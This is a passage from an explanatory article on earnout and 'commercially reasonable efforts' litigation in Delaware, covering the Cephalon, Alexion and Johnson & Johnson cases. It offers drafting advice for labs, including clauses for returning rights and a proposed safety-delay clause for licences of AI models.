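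The sellers had an email in which a Teva manager called the oesophagus project scientifically viable but suggested that the $200 million payment might be its "killer". This did not help them, because the judge, Glasscock, held in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2024) that the buyer could count the milestone payments among its costs, along with what it could earn by using the money elsewhere. He had earlier considered comparing Teva with real companies, but after the trial he found this "unworkable" because none faced the same conditions. He asked instead whether a reasonable company with the same costs and risks would have continued in its own interest, and concluded that it would not. In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision for his reasons.

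Under this reading, a lab can weaken its own protection by negotiating a larger payment. In the example above, the partner can stop if the promised payment is 50, but with a payment of 30 it would expect to gain 5 and would have to continue.

The sellers complained that a clause like this forbids only decisions that would hurt the buyer anyway. Glasscock replied that they could have bargained for more. A partner with a competing product might also argue that a reasonable company in its position would consider the sales that product stood to lose. That question didn't come up in the case, but if a court accepted the argument, the clause would permit the kind of shelving that labs fear most. A lab should therefore ask for wording that bars the partner from considering its milestone payments or the effect on its other products.

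### Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion

Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 for an antibody against rare diseases in which the immune system attacks healthy cells. It paid $400 million upfront and promised another $800 million tied to eight milestones. For seven years, Alexion had to develop the antibody with the efforts "typically used" by similar companies for similar products, considering factors such as safety, competition and expected profit, but it did not have to act against "prudent business judgment".

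Contamination ruined most of the drug supply, and the pandemic halted the trials. In April 2020 Alexion moved much of the project's money to other drugs because it had told investors it would launch ten products by 2023. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021, promising its shareholders $500 million in recurring savings and other benefits. Alexion ended the project that December, citing signs that the drug was causing immune reactions and building up in patients' bodies.

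In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Judge Zurn (2024) ruled that ending the project broke the contract. The clinical trial had recorded no serious side effects, and the drug was doing what Alexion had hoped. The build-up was only a "hypothetical risk", which a typical company would have investigated. She concluded that AstraZeneca's pursuit of savings had influenced or driven the decision.

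Like Glasscock, Zurn found no company similar enough for a direct comparison. But she used four competitors as evidence of what a typical company would do, and all four had carried on. Alexion's contract defined its duty by what typical companies would consider, so a private target such as ten launches by 2023 did not excuse stopping. Under Cephalon's contract, Alexion could at least have argued that its other drugs were a better use of its money. Alexion's drug, unlike Cephalon's, also had not failed a trial or received three rejections from the FDA.

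Zurn found that the 2020 funding cut also fell short of the promised effort, but the sellers got no damages for it because they couldn't prove that it had caused them to miss a milestone. So a partner may be able to neglect a project for months without paying damages, even if the lab can prove the neglect.

Zurn (2025) awarded the sellers $180.9 million for the project's termination. She multiplied each missed payment by the probability of reaching its milestone and discounted the result to the date Alexion broke the contract. The seven payments totaled $670 million, so the award was 27% of the maximum. She also awarded the sellers $130 million for an eighth milestone that the drug had already reached. In August 2026 the two sides were still working out the final judgment, according to Zurn (2026), and an appeal would normally have to wait for it.

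### Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. It also promised up to $2.35 billion in milestone payments, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts And Earnouts* (2026), but paid none of them.

This contract used an inward-facing standard, meaning J&J had to give Auris's robot the effort it usually gave its own priority devices. The sellers could therefore use J&J's treatment of its own Velys robot as evidence. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the trial court found that J&J had treated Auris's robot worse than Velys and had acted intentionally to avoid the payments. The court awarded more than $1 billion, including damages for fraud.

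An inward-facing clause worked well for these sellers because J&J had a favoured product of its own to compare with theirs. Such a clause would protect a lab much less if the partner routinely neglected its own projects.

In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling but reversed one part, which had accounted for about $300 million (*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, 2026). The first milestone required clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale, but that route became unavailable. The trial court had held that J&J must then seek clearance through the FDA's route for new kinds of device. It relied on an implied duty of good faith that courts sometimes use to fill gaps in a contract, but the Supreme Court refused to fill this gap. A lab should therefore tie a milestone to the result it wants, such as permission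 to sell the product, rather than to one way of getting it.

### From company sales to licences

The phrase "commercially reasonable efforts" appears in licences too, and Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on the Meaning of "Commercially Reasonable Efforts"* (2024) offers drafting advice for both kinds of contract. Courts will still start from the wording of the particular licence, and those outside Delaware may read the same words differently.

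Leaving the phrase undefined might even help a lab. Zurn noted that Delaware courts then require a company to "take all reasonable steps" towards the promised result. But Glasscock pointed out that the cases behind this rule were about completing a merger, and he wouldn't apply it where the buyer had complete discretion over a drug.

The remedies are harder to apply to a lab, because former shareholders mostly want money, while a lab may want to finish the research. Ception's sellers did ask for the rights to reslizumab, but Glasscock found no breach, so he didn't have to decide whether to grant them. The parties to a licence can settle this in advance by specifying when the rights return and what comes with them.

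### What has to come back

Getting a licence back is of little use to a lab that can't make the drug or show regulators the trial results. Reslizumab shows how much a lab might need. Ception had licensed the drug from two other companies, so Ception's sellers would have needed those rights as well. Teva had built a factory in Germany just to make the drug, so anyone who took it over would probably have needed Teva to keep supplying it for a while or to teach another manufacturer how to make it.

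A useful return-of-rights clause therefore covers at least:

- all trial data, including failures, and the right to use the partner's filings with regulators
- remaining stocks of the drug, with records of how the partner made them
- manufacturing methods and other know-how, with staff to explain them for a fixed period
- continued supply at an agreed price until the lab finds another source
- a promise not to sue the lab under patents the partner obtained during the alliance

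The quality of the materials also matters. Some of the drug supply that Alexion took over from Syntimmune did not meet manufacturing standards. In one case, a contractor had moved production to a different room without checking whether the change might affect the drug, and more than 8,900 vials went to waste. Zurn (2026) awarded Alexion the cost of replacing the defective batches, an amount later corrected to about $12 million. Alexion also wanted about $375 million for the effect on the deal's value, but it had no admissible estimate of what the delay cost. A small lab that received bad materials from a former partner could lose a year in the same way and might not survive the delay.

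In Häussler's survey of 30 German alliances, dealmakers considered the right to keep developing the technology freely after termination one of the five most important rights, and 26 of the contracts covered it. She explains that a young lab may have built its whole business on one technology, while the partner fears that the lab will use the partner's money to bring out an improved version. On average, the labs' share of the right to develop the technology further was 58%, but their share of the right to use it exclusively after termination was 46%. A lab without exclusivity may struggle to attract a new partner, because its old one could still compete.

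Only 18 of the 30 contracts specified who could delay or shelve the project, and the labs' share of that right averaged 36%. The sample is small, but it suggests that German labs had more success securing a way to continue a project after it was stopped than controlling the decision to stop it.

### Lawsuits, weak projects and late money

Vague contractual duties lead to expensive litigation. The Alexion trial lasted seven days and involved more than 3,400 exhibits, and the court still had to appoint its own expert afterwards to help decide the dispute over the drug supply. In May 2026, a Delaware judge dismissed most of a similar claim against the device maker Zimmer Biomet, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Largely Dismisses Post-Merger Earnout Claims* (2026).

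Strict duties avoid some of these arguments but can make partners continue bad projects. If a contract requires a large trial by 2028, the partner may have to run it even after a smaller one has shown that the drug doesn't work. Guedj found that drug companies already continued alliance projects too readily, which he blamed on rigid contracts. A better strict clause would let the partner stop at any time, as long as it returns the rights to the lab. If the partner missed the deadline without stopping, the rights would go back to the lab automatically.

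Damages also arrive too late to save the research. Alexion ended its project in December 2021, and more than four and a half years later the court had not entered a final judgment. Ception's sellers sued in 2018 and lost in 2025. Repligen, with about 15 employees after Lilly left, could hardly have paid for a case like that. Interest can compensate shareholders for the wait, but by then the scientists have found other jobs and the patents are closer to expiring.

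For a lab that wants to continue its work, getting its rights back quickly is more useful than a strong claim for damages. The contract could let an independent expert decide within 60 days whether the partner has missed its obligations, and the lab could pursue any money later. Even with its rights back, the lab would still have to find someone to pay for the work.

### Shelving an AI model

A partner with a non-exclusive licence can't shelve an AI model, because the lab can keep developing and selling it. The lab is at risk when its partner has exclusive rights or supplies its computing power. For a time, Microsoft held exclusive rights from OpenAI and, through Azure, was also its only cloud provider.

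Suppose a small lab gives a medical software company the exclusive right to sell its model for reading X-rays, and runs the model on that company's chips. If the company loses interest, the lab needs the model's weights, the training data and code, and the hospitals' reports of mistakes to continue the work. It also needs chips to run the model while it looks for another supplier. The lab might not be able to afford them at a higher price, so the contract should guarantee them at the existing price for perhaps a year.

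A duty to commercialize creates another problem in AI. If a partner must sell a model by a certain date, or a lab must deliver one, then waiting for a safety test could break the contract. Zurn's ruling gives some protection, since she expected a typical company to respond to a possible danger by gathering more data. But she also held that a hypothetical risk did not justify ending the project, and the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon may remain hypothetical until researchers have spent months testing it. The contract should say explicitly that such a delay is allowed. This is one possible wording:

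> Delaying the model for safety does not breach either side's duty to develop, deliver or sell it. The side that delays must have written evidence that release could cause serious harm, share it within ten days, and use the delay to test the model or reduce the risk. All deadlines move back by the length of the delay. An independent reviewer will examine the evidence every 60 days and may end the exception. The exception does not cover a delay intended to save money, avoid a payment or protect another product. If the partner delays for more than a year, its rights return to the lab with all test results, but the lab may not release the model until the reviewer finds that the lab has dealt with the risk.

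The words "could cause" matter because a lab should be able to delay before anyone is injured. The duty to use the time for testing and the ban on delays with a commercial purpose distinguish a safety delay from shelving. Purpose is hard to prove, and Zurn needed a long trial and many internal documents to establish Alexion's purpose. But a reviewer who checked the evidence every 60 days would at least catch a partner that had stopped testing.

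The last sentence of the draft deals with a conflict between the two protections. Without it, a partner could hold back a dangerous model for good reasons and lose the rights to the lab, which could then release the model the next day. The reviewer might be too cautious and keep a harmless model off the market, so both sides would need to agree in advance on what the tests must show. Even then, the exception would only remove the contractual penalty for waiting, and the lab would still lose sales while its rivals went ahead.
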